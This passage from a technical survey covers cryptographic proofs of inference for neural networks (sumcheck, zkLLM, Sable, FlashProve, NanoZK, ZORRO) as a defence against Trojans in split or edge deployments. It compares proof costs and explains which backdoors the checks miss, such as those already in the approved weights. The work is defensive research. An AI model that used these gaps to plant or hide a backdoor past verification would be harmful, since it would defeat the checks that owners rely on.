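A proof of inference lets a checker verify a node's output without trusting the node's hardware. The node sends its output with a proof that the output equals F(W, x), where F is the agreed computation, x is the input and W is the weights, to which the owner holds a commitment. If a Trojan changes the output, the node has only a negligible probability of producing a valid proof. The checker needs neither the weights nor a second copy of the layer.

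Most such systems turn each matrix product into a claim about a very long sum. In each round of the sumcheck protocol, the checker sends a random challenge and the prover's reply halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. For non-linear steps, the prover shows that every input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes another system from the same month. The table compares both with zkLLM, an earlier system for which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports measurements.

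| System | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | one run of Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | the next token after a 1,024-token prompt, Llama 4 | 58.8 s | 18.8 MB | about 21 s |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the models, hardware and guarantees differ. For example, FlashProve hides the weights, unlike Sable. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long to prove a computation as to perform it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Xia and colleagues describe an overhead of about a thousand times for proving a step of fine-tuning.

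These proofs also require a precisely defined integer version of the model. Solberg found that Sable's version chose the same next token as the original model at 86.3% of positions, although its scores on two standard benchmarks stayed within 1.7 points of the original's for the two newer models tested. According to Solberg, FlashProve also doesn't detect when someone cuts a reply short, because the beginning of a correct reply is itself correct.

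#### Can an edge node afford one?

An edge node probably can't prove that it ran its share of a large model correctly. A proof takes much more memory than the computation because the prover has to account for every intermediate value. Sable needed up to 188 gigabytes of ordinary memory in addition to a powerful graphics card, and FlashProve needed about 260. Even if a Raspberry Pi could match Sable's ratio of proving time to computation time, a layer that takes a tenth of a second to compute would take four to five seconds to prove.

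Proving each layer separately would suit a split network better. *NanoZK* (2026) does this for a language model and links the proofs with hashes, short codes that identify each intermediate result. Each proof is only a few kilobytes. In the running example, node 3 would prove that its output array, identified by one hash, is f₃ of its input array, identified by another. Nodes 2 and 4 would do the same for their layers. Node 5 could then detect a false array even if several nodes in a row were malicious. Proving can run in parallel after the network has given its answer, but this doesn't reduce the work for each layer.

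Proofs that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method in which the prover commits to all its intermediate values and reveals a few at random. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for the same Llama model, compared with zkLLM's 388 seconds. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that security against a prover who invents all the intermediate values is still an open problem for this approach. The method is also better suited to detecting a provider who substitutes a different model than to detecting a Trojan that changes a few values.

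An owner who can buy a second device from an unrelated supplier can check a node's output by running the same computation on both. Duplication requires about twice the computation of an unchecked run, while a proof requires 40 times or more. Proofs are more attractive when a stranger runs the only copy of a large model.

### The right weights may still be bad

Every check in this section compares a node's output with what the approved weights should produce, so none can detect a backdoor that was already in those weights. The backdoor's wrong answer is still F(W, x), so duplicate nodes return the same result, Freivalds' check passes, and the proof is valid.

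The checks are more useful against attacks that need both a model and a chip. They would accept HAMLOCK's altered weights but reject the output once its circuit activates. They would also detect the chip described by Warnecke and colleagues, which swaps the model's weights.

Cryptographers can also prove statements about the weights themselves. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes a way to prove that a secret network satisfies a mathematical guarantee. For a digit classifier with three layers of only 20 neurons, the proof took 45 seconds. But a guarantee that covers only small changes to an image would not rule out a backdoor triggered by a conspicuous sticker.

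*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) applies proofs to split training. Each participant has to examine its part of the model for signs of a backdoor, discard the most suspicious version and prove that it did so correctly. A malicious participant must either expose its backdoor or fail the proof. In tests, this kept attack success rates below 6% and added less than ten seconds for a part with a million weights. The proof shows only that the participant carried out the examination correctly, so backdoors that the examination can't recognise, such as those of Goldwasser and colleagues, would still come with a valid proof.
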